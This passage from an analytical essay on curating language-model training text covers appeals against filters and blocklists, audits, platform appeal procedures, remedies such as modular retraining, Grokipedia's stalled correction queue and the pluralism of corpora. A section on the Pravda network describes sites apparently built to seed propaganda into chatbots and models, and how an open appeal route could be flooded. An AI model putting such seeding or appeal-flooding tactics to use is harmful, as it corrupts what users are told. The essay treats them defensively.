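| Correction | Change this answer or article | A journalist finds that Grokipedia has confused him with a baseball coach |
| Appeal | Review the rule, score or weight | A nurse asks why a blocklist removed her site |

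A developer can grant an opt-out, a takedown or a correction without asking whether it chose its text well. Opt-outs and takedowns also only remove text from a corpus, so they can't help someone who wants to be included.

Work on standards has concentrated on opt-outs. A publisher can use its robots.txt file to block a crawler, but it can allow search and forbid training only if the company gives each purpose its own crawler name. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is defining signals that would separate these uses. *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, a critical post by a participant, describes how the group changed its definition of training. Until a meeting in Toronto in March 2026, the definition covered using a page to produce a "foundation model". Some participants feared that companies would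 deny that their models were foundation models. The new definition covers producing or refining any AI model that can generate content.

The post objects that nothing enforces the signals, and that such broad wording could stop AI systems from summarising or translating pages for readers. The fear about summaries seems overstated, since a model can summarise a page it wasn't trained on. The post's better point is that publishers and site operators set the signals, and the people who rely on a model's answers have no say when a publisher opts out.

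### Who could bring an appeal

The owner of an excluded site has the simplest claim, because she can point to a decision that affected her. She may also have a commercial motive, but the exclusion could still be a mistake.

A group whose speech a filter removes needs to show a pattern of removals. One speaker of African American English loses little if C4's word list drops one page, and the developer could call that page an exception. The harm lies in the pattern, which an organisation could demonstrate by running the filter on a large sample. The developer can check this evidence no matter who submits it, so it has little reason to require that the organisation speak for everyone who uses the dialect before hearing the appeal.

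A person whom a model misdescribes has a strong interest at stake but often seeks the wrong remedy. She needs the model's answer corrected quickly, and a new corpus might not do that. She would have grounds for an appeal if she could show that curation contributed to the error, for instance because a filter had removed the accurate pages about her and kept the gossip.

Weights are harder to appeal than exclusions, because a bad weight may not exclude anybody. If a corpus counts 500 copies of a press release as 500 documents, no publisher is excluded, but the model's users are worse off. Members of the public therefore have to be able to challenge weights. To keep the number of appeals manageable, a developer could limit public appeals to rules and weights and ask for some evidence, such as a count or a small experiment.

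The adviser might do better to challenge the tests than the weight. Test results determined most of Dolma 3's weights, for example. If no test covers housing law, adding text about it will rarely raise a score. She could propose questions that tenants ask, and the developer could rerun its procedure with them included. The developer might still decide that the gain was too small, but she could then see what it had weighed against her request.

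### Two procedures built for posts

Large social media platforms already handle many appeals. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users three steps to follow when a platform removes or demotes their posts.

1. **Statement of reasons (Article 17).** The company tells the user what it did, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to contest the decision.
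2. **Internal complaint (Article 20).** The user can complain free of charge for at least six months. The platform must reverse an unfounded decision, and it can't leave the complaint to software alone.
3. **Outside settlement (Article 21).** The user can go to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the result doesn't bind it. Either side can still go to court.

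People use the internal step far more than the outside one. According to the European Commission, users have contested about 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. A second look often changes the result, but these percentages aren't error rates for all platform decisions, because people tend to appeal when they think they have a case.

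Each step would need changes to handle a filter. A platform can notify its users through their accounts, but a developer may have no address for the nurse. It could instead offer a lookup page where she enters her domain and learns whether the crawler reached it, which rule dropped it and by what margin. The person who reviews her complaint would have to examine how the rule treats similar sites as well as hers. Six months is a poor deadline for a corpus that developers may reuse for years. A better one would fall shortly before the developer fixes the text for its next model. An outside body would need access to the filter and a sample of the pages it dropped, and the power to require the developer to run a test.

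Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds through a trust, works more like a supreme court. Users can appeal to it after using up Meta's own appeals, and the Board picks a few cases that raise wider questions. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, reversing Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. Because the Board seeks out difficult cases, this percentage is even less useful as an error rate.

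Hearing a few representative cases suits filters well, since one bad rule can affect a million pages. But Meta must obey the Board only on the individual post. It must respond to the Board's broader recommendations but can reject them. If a developer copied this arrangement, its board could order the nurse's site restored but could only recommend dropping the word list, which might restore thousands of others. A board for training text would need at least some binding power over rules, such as being able to make a developer retest a filter and publish the result.

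### Why most errors would never reach an appeal

Suppose a developer uses a blocklist of 4 million domains, and 1% of them are listed wrongly. One in ten owners of the wrongly listed sites finds out, and one in five of those owners appeals. One in a thousand owners of the rightly listed sites also appeals, hoping to succeed anyway. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that reviewers never make a mistake.

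| | Wrongly listed | Rightly listed |
|---|---|---|
| Domains on the list | 40,000 | 3,960,000 |
| Appeals | 800 | 3,960 |
| Domains restored | 800 | 0 |
| Domains still blocked | 39,200 | 3,960,000 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 98% of the errors in place. If half of the wrongly blocked owners found out and half of those appealed, 30,000 errors would remain. The owners who appealed would also be unrepresentative. A company with staff who monitor its web traffic would be more likely to notice the block than a retired nurse, and an abandoned site with useful old pages has nobody to file an appeal.

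The developer would be misled if it judged the list's accuracy by the share of appeals that succeed. It would uphold 800 of 4,760 appeals, or 17%, although only 1% of the list is wrong. If more spammers appealed, the success rate would fall even if the list stayed the same.

An audit avoids this by choosing the cases at random. The auditors draw 1,000 domains from the list, look at each one and count the mistakes. If they find ten, they estimate an error rate of 1%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

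1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the rate they found and *n* the number of domains they checked. Here it gives 0.6 percentage points. The formula is rough when errors are this rare, and a more suitable method (the Wilson interval) gives a range of 0.5% to 1.8%. The list would therefore contain somewhere between about 22,000 and 73,000 wrongly blocked domains. That is a wide range, but even its lower end is many times the 800 errors that appeals uncovered. If two people each spent five minutes on every domain, the audit would take them about 167 hours in total.

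The auditors' own mistakes matter at such low error rates. If they wrongly faulted 1% of the correct entries, they would report an error rate of about 2%, double the true one. Two reviewers should therefore judge each domain separately and then discuss their disagreements. Sampling by domain also gives a hobby page the same chance of selection as a national newspaper, so the auditors might draw a second sample in proportion to the amount of text on each site.

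Ten errors are too few to show much about who is affected. But if six of them were health sites, the auditors could sample another 1,000 from the blocked health sites alone. If they found 50 errors, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take 1.4 points, and the developer could then repair the rule that caused them. That would restore sites whose owners never knew they were blocked. Individual appeals would still help auditors decide where to look, and the nurse shouldn't have to wait until a random sample happens to include her case.

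### What a successful appeal could change

The fastest remedy is to change what a system retrieves. Klonick and DiResta describe how Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10% to around 2% in September 2025. Outside analysts spent weeks looking for an explanation, and investors drove Reddit's share price down by more than 10%. A developer could use the same control to bring an excluded source into answers within days. This works only when the system searches, and the developer can reverse it without notice.

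During post-training, a developer can add examples that teach the model to answer a group of questions better. This works better for an appeal about a known set of questions than for one about a large body of missing knowledge.

**Further training on the missing text** changes a model more deeply, as the experiment with scripted Chinese news showed, but it can damage other abilities. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on one type of text each. After 50 billion tokens of news, a copy's score for writing news rose from 76.0 to 77.7, while its score on the MMLU exam fell from 55.9 to 36.4. A developer would normally mix in some of the earlier training text to limit this forgetting, which adds to the cost.

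**Modules that someone can add or remove.** FlexOlmo is an attempt to get the benefit of further training without the damage. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with several parallel modules and a router that picks some of them to process each token. Shi and colleagues first trained a model on a trillion tokens of public web text. For each extra source, they placed a new module beside a frozen copy of the public model and trained only that module and a list of numbers that the router uses to match text to it. Because all the new modules were trained to work with the same frozen model, they could also work with one another without being trained together. To withdraw a source, an operator deletes its module and its entry in the router, without retraining the model.

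The full version had eight modules, one for public text and seven for sources such as news, academic papers and Reddit. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed on unrelated tasks. In a smaller test with four sources, though, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, lower than the 51.5 scored by a model trained on all the text together with twice the computing power. With equal computing power, and so only half the data, the jointly trained model scored 46.3.

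The main limitation for appeals is size. Each module learned from 50 billion tokens, which a large publisher or a group of publishers might supply but a nurse's website could not. Deleting a module also removes only what that module learned. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news from the public text beforehand, but on the real web, copies of a newspaper's articles would remain on other sites and so in the public module. Adding a module also doesn't give a source a fixed weight, because the router sets that weight separately for each token.

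The most complete remedy is to change the filter or weight before the next training run. Shi and colleagues needed 512 high-end chips for three days to train their small public model, and a leading model takes far more, so no developer will retrain a model for one appeal. But developers regularly train new models anyway, and restoring some pages adds almost nothing to the cost. The appellant has to wait for the new model, and she depends on the developer to apply the decision to the new corpus and on other developers who copied the old filter to notice that it has changed.

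A developer can combine these remedies. If it upheld the nurse's appeal, it could add her site to its search index that week and record the change for the next corpus.

### Grokipedia's unanswered queue

Grokipedia's correction form shows how an appeal route can fail even when people use it sensibly. The entry on ChatGPT shows how abruptly the reviews stopped in April 2026. Grok approved 12 suggestions made on April 24 and had ruled on none of the later ones when DiResta and Robertson published their findings in August. Junk doesn't explain the halt, since 97% of all submissions were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had been accepting 76.5% of those. (DiResta isn't a disinterested observer, having earlier reported false claims in her own Grokipedia entry, but anyone could check the queue.)

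In August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People had submitted about 216 a week since April, or roughly 3,000 in total, so most of the backlog was probably older than the freeze. A published count of unanswered requests might have given an early warning.

The record of past decisions had also become unreliable. Each suggestion was linked to a passage, and a mass rewrite on March 14 broke many of these links. The site then relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. On the actress Prunella Scales's page, nine of ten approved edits were marked as rejected, though the changes were apparently still in the article. An appeals log for a corpus could fail in the same way if it identified text only by its position in a version that the developer later replaced.

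When Grokipedia began accepting edits again, the edits also became easier to follow. IT Home's *Musk's AI Wikipedia Grokipedia Releases Version 0.3* (2026) (in Chinese) described a redesigned home page that lists recent edits.

Even when it worked, the form dealt with only one passage at a time. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 Grokipedia articles with their Wikipedia counterparts and found that Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and journalistic sources, and more user-generated content and publications from think tanks and campaign groups. This pattern doesn't prove that Grokipedia's articles are less accurate, but a reader who objected to it could only request thousands of separate changes. A Wikipedia editor could instead challenge the rating of a source.

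### Appeals from people who plant text

An open appeal route would also attract people who want to influence models. The Pravda network, which the French government agency Viginum exposed in 2024, consists of well over a hundred websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers, the group suspected that they were really aimed at search engines and language models.

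Researchers disagree about how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. That August, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that four chatbots repeated such claims in 5% of their answers and cited the network in 8%. NewsGuard built its questions around false claims the network was known to spread, which probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects with little reliable coverage. Some of the chatbots in these tests searched the web, so neither test can show how much the models had learned from the network in pretraining.

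If a developer blocked these sites, their operators could use language models to write and file appeals for all of them in an afternoon. A site that won its appeal would enter the corpus with a ruling that it belonged there. Even a few honest enthusiasts can dominate a queue, as on Grokipedia, where 13 people filed 42.6% of all human suggestions.

Some seeding is harder to condemn, such as the passages on animal welfare that Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, has added to 115 Wikipedia articles. Supporters have promoted such edits as a cheap way to influence language models. If the passages are accurate and follow Wikipedia's rules, the volunteers' motives are not a good reason for a curator to remove them. She might still limit how often the model trains on them, so that a small campaign doesn't give the subject more weight than it warrants.

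A developer can make appeals harder to abuse while keeping them open to honest appellants. It can treat sites that share an owner or most of their text as one appellant. It can also refuse to reopen a case without new evidence, as Wikipedia's editors do with source ratings. Reviewers should examine whether a site corrects its errors, since a propagandist can imitate a reliable site's style more easily than its record. Publishing the appeals would let other people point out connections the reviewers missed. Random audits are the hardest part of the system to flood, because the auditors select exclusions at random, however many appeals are filed.

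## One corpus for everyone or several

An appeal or an audit can correct a filter that doesn't do what its developer intended, but it can't help someone who disagrees with the intention. The tenants' adviser might lose her appeal because the developer prefers school knowledge to housing law and has explained why. Both preferences are reasonable. She could use another model, unless the other developers share this developer's preference or reuse its filter.

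Pluralism here means letting several reasonable standards for selecting text coexist. The basic case for it is that if everyone uses one filter, one contested view of what text is worth learning from prevails even though the disagreement hasn't been resolved, and the filter's mistakes affect every model at once.

### The argument from shared error

A mistake that every model makes is hard to notice. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. If they learned the same errors from the same text, both will be wrong on 10%, and a user who checks one against the other will be falsely reassured when they agree.

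Sharing a method can do harm even if that method is better than the alternatives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for a simple model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can rely on its own recruiter or on an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm and it ranks the wrong person first, the second firm hires the next person on the same flawed list instead of using an independent ranking.

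Under two general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy, higher than the recruiters', at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet at that level, both firms would do better on average if both used recruiters. One of the conditions is that a firm benefits when the firm choosing before it ranks candidates less accurately.

The theorem doesn't cover every level of accuracy. If the shared algorithm were nearly perfect, both firms would still do best by using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much related hiring markets could lose and concludes that the overall risk doesn't seem grave. Chatbots, unlike the firms, also don't compete for the same candidate. The part of the argument that applies to training text is the value of an independent second opinion.

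### How much developers share

Common Crawl is foundational for training most language models, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), which puts its size at probably more than 100 trillion tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that refined versions of it made up over 80% of the corpora behind GPT-3 and Llama. (For GPT-3, that is Common Crawl's share of the text OpenAI had collected, not its lower weight in training.)

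Developers who start from the same archive could still filter it differently, but many share filters too. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a French-led project that included FineWeb-Edu in its training data. Apertus, a public model from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, also included it. The model's English web text comes from overlapping subsets of Common Crawl, and Hugging Face's educational classifier selected two of the three main subsets (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). People who choose Apertus as an alternative to commercial models are therefore still using a model whose English text was partly selected by a grading scale about school curricula.

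A very different corpus is possible. The French company Pleias built *Common Corpus* (2025) from text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. When its developers compared it with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains, less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for most commercial corpora.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models from different companies.

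The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of that gap is legitimate, since a weak applicant should do badly with any competent recruiter.

Two models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each answer option. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

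But this method can hide shared errors, because if all the models in a sample learned the same mistake, it treats the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the models appeared unrelated. The correlation emerged as they added other companies' models. On the larger leaderboard, which consists mostly of open models, they found two clusters that corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to the subjects the models were good at. Some shared error on that leaderboard is therefore probably real, but they couldn't tell whether the same was true of the smaller one.

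Other figures need similar care. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) corrects for how common each feature is and still finds that four models from competing developers misjudge the features of 300 writing systems in almost the same directions.

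None of these comparisons isolates training text as the cause, because developers also use similar architectures and post-training. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, did isolate shared data, though they used small classifiers and tables of personal records instead of language models. They measured

share of people whom every model fails ÷ product of the models' failure rates

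If two models each fail 20% of people, both should fail 4% by chance. If both actually fail 8%, the ratio is 2.

The researchers trained classifiers for separate tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. In one condition the classifiers learned from the same people's records, and in the other from different people's records in the same dataset. Sharing records generally raised the ratio but left the overall error rates almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect.

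A second experiment, with photographs, gave the opposite result. Classifiers built on one large shared model were less likely to fail the same people than classifiers trained from scratch on a small dataset. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the large model's broad training data kept the classifiers from learning the small dataset's quirks. If that is right, one broad corpus could be better than several narrow ones.

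### Four designs

Developers can make curation more plural at several stages. The table compares four designs by cost, who chooses the perspectives, and how each might affect factual accuracy.

| Design | Main cost | Who chooses | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool several filters | Scoring each page more than once | Whoever picks the filters | Little change unless one filter checks reliability |
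| Keep source labels in training | A few extra tokens per document | The curator, though users can ask for a particular source | Could improve if the model learns which sources to trust |
| Build separate corpora | A full training run for each | The government, institution or community that builds each one | Depends on the builder, and on how much text it has |
| Add plural answers later | Extra post-training or prompting | The developer, and sometimes the user | Can fall if the model treats facts as opinions |

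### Pooling several filters

In the simplest version, a developer keeps any page that at least one of several filters accepts. Suppose three filters each wrongly reject half of the useful forum posts. If their errors are independent, all three will reject only 12.5% of those posts (0.5³). But if all three give textbook prose the highest scores, they will mostly reject the same posts, and pooling the filters will recover few of them. The developer therefore needs filters that apply different standards, for instance one trained on pages that housing advisers consider useful.

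Blending can preserve much of what each filter does well. The 60/40 mix in *SmolLM2* nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on tests of school knowledge and DCLM on one test of common sense. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared eight mixtures of differently filtered text by training a small model further on each. Average accuracy ranged only from 44.7% to 45.4%. A developer could therefore add a filter for variety and lose very little accuracy, although these mixtures overlapped and a more unusual filter might lower accuracy more.

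Pooling also lets in more bad text, because a propagandist has to get past only one of the filters. Whoever picks the filters still decides whose standards apply. Even if a developer invited outside groups to supply examples of good text, it would have to choose the groups.

### Keeping source labels

Most training text reaches a model with no indication of its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a simple way to add one. The developer puts each page's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training, then leaves the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model also works without them.

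Labeling documents by source can make training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched, on average across nine tasks, a model trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Labels for educational quality or for topic and format brought no such gain. A developer might therefore adopt source labels to save money, regardless of its views on pluralism.

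The labels can also do harm when a prompt is short, as many questions to chatbots are. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with them did better on long prompts but worse on short ones, because they had become less able to infer the kind of document from a little text.

Faster learning doesn't show that a model can match claims to their sources. The small earlier experiments with invented newspapers suggest that models can learn which sources are reliable. A more direct test would ask a model trained with labels how two real newspapers had covered the same strike, and compare its answers with those of a model trained without them.

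A web address also doesn't always show who wrote something. Most of the scripted Chinese news that Waight and colleagues traced had spread to other sites, so one article could influence a model as if hundreds of publishers had independently expressed the same opinion.

### Separate corpora for countries and communities

Building separate corpora offers the most independence but is the most expensive option. The Apertus team trained its larger model on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that a year after its release, the model had passed four million downloads, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. The Swiss AI Initiative now offers version 1.5, which adds reasoning and accepts inputs other than text.

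Smaller teams have to settle for weaker models. In *Wikipedia's political bias*, published in The Signpost, Clayoquot and Bayer point out that the largest model Pleias had trained on Common Corpus had 3 billion parameters, while the Common Pile team's models had 7 billion and competed with Meta's smallest Llama 2 model from 2023. They doubt that either corpus could support a model as good as the leading commercial ones.

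The Apertus corpus is less Swiss than its reputation suggests. Its text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English, but the technical report lists additional Swiss data only as a possibility that the team had not used. The team's most distinctive choice was to apply website opt-outs retroactively. If a website was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, the team removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. Accurate news sites block crawlers more often than inaccurate ones, so the rule probably also made the remaining news less reliable.

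**Small languages.** The Apertus team had quality filters for only 20 languages besides English and toxicity filters for nine languages in all. The other languages have much less text on the web, so the team applied neither filter to them. To keep the languages in proportion, it used a random third of their text, and later a random tenth. Speakers of those languages avoid the filters' biases but lose whatever protection the filters give. Losing that protection matters in a language such as Uyghur, where state media supply a large share of the web text.

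Speakers of a language can sometimes contribute tools as well as text. By October 2026, Apertus had become much better at translating into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The organisation that represents Romansh speakers attributes this partly to its own translation system, according to the article *Lia Rumantscha* (in German). *Plurification in/of language technology* (2026) argues that adding languages isn't enough, because communities may contribute text and labour while the decisions and benefits stay elsewhere. By that standard, it matters whether Romansh speakers could reject a data filter, as well as whether the model works in Romansh.

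**Governments.** *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) draws on South Korea's experience to argue that societies should govern the use of their own cultural archives in training. Noh thinks societies that don't will depend on systems built by others, based on assumptions those societies never chose. This argument supports digitising novels and folk songs, but it is riskier to apply to news and politics. Where the government controls what the press publishes, a national corpus would carry the official line into the model, and state funding would make it harder for curators to refuse to include it. Publishing the corpus and the filters, as the Apertus team did with its data pipeline, at least lets outsiders look for a slant.

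Contributors could run a corpus instead. In *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) propose models inspired by Wikipedia and trained on text that people give willingly. They acknowledge problems of scale, quality control and bias among volunteers. A volunteer corpus would overrepresent people with time to spare, as Wikipedia's discussions do.

Separate models may also drive people further apart. If conservatives and progressives each used a model trained mostly on their own side's writing, neither group would see the other's best arguments, and each model would reinforce what its users already thought. Wikipedia bans competing articles on the same subject for a similar reason. The objection is weaker for corpora divided by language, because people who share a language disagree about politics and an honest curator would include writing from all sides. Adding modules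 to a shared base model, as FlexOlmo does, would also give communities some common ground, and it would cost less than training separate models.

### Adding plural answers to one corpus

A developer can keep a single corpus and still make the model's answers more varied. In *Fragile Foundations*, Washington (2025) recommends avoiding "training data monocultures", but also criticises the decision to give users one authoritative answer where a search engine would offer pages of possibilities.

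Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguish three kinds of pluralism in a model. They differ in how the model would respond if someone asked whether 16-year-olds should vote:

- An **Overton pluralistic** model sets out the range of reasonable positions in one answer.
- A **steerable** model answers from a particular perspective when the user asks for it, such as that of a liberal or a traditionalist.
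- A **distributional** model gives different answers on different occasions, in the same proportions as some population. If 30% of Canadians favour the change, about 30% of its answers do.

The developer of an Overton model decides which positions are reasonable. A steerable model leaves more of that choice to the user, within limits the developer sets. The developer of a distributional model has to choose which population's answers it should match, and Canadians will give different proportions of each answer than Brazilians.

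The three methods also risk spreading falsehoods in different ways. If a fifth of a population believed that vaccines cause autism, a distributional model that treated this as a matter of opinion would repeat the claim to a fifth of its users. A steerable model could produce a confident defence of it on request. An Overton model might list it beside the medical evidence, which would be false balance unless the developer also applied something like Wikipedia's due weight rule. Developers can limit the damage by using these methods only for questions of value and policy, although people also disagree about which questions those are.

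Making a model's answers more varied after pretraining takes little effort and may not need any further training. Researchers who described models' similar answers to open questions as an "Artificial Hivemind" concluded that training was the remedy. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that prompting alone reliably made answers more diverse. They also argue that much of the reported similarity arose because the original study compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated ones, though some similarity remained under a stricter comparison.

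A model can vary its wording without offering more viewpoints, and it can't give a good account of an argument that filters removed from its training data. Sorensen and colleagues also present evidence that standard post-training may make a model's answers less representative of the population's. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) warns that "a population simulated from several models is not several populations," so a developer can't solve this problem by asking several models to stand in for different groups.

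### Wikipedia's language editions

Separate communities have edited Wikipedia's language editions for more than two decades. In a 2010 study of 25 editions, Brent Hecht and Darren Gergle found that about three-quarters of all concepts had an article in only one of them. A curator who relied on the English edition alone would therefore miss most of the subjects that other communities chose to cover.

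Croatian Wikipedia shows how such a community can fail. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled it and gave it a far-right slant. They played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and blocked editors who objected. In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised students not to use it. The group kept control so long because Wikipedia's editions are self-governing.

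Serbian Wikipedia was about the same size and age as the Croatian edition and faced similar pressures, but it largely escaped capture. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024), Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill interviewed members of both communities to find out why. They propose that three things together made the Croatian edition vulnerable: it was a valuable target, its early leaders had been slow to share authority, and its members relied more on personal relationships than on formal procedures.

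A community corpus could be captured in the same way, and the damage would be harder to notice. Croatian readers could compare an article with the Serbian or Bosnian version, since the languages are mutually intelligible, and editors could eventually rewrite it. A model trained on the Croatian edition in 2019 would have kept the slant until its developer retrained it. Developers also tend to give Wikipedia a prominent place in training, and the Apertus team added its multilingual Wikipedia text in the last stage of pretraining, where text usually has the most influence. A curator who treats a community's encyclopedia as the best record of its views should first check who controls it, for example by comparing its articles on disputed events with those in neighbouring languages.
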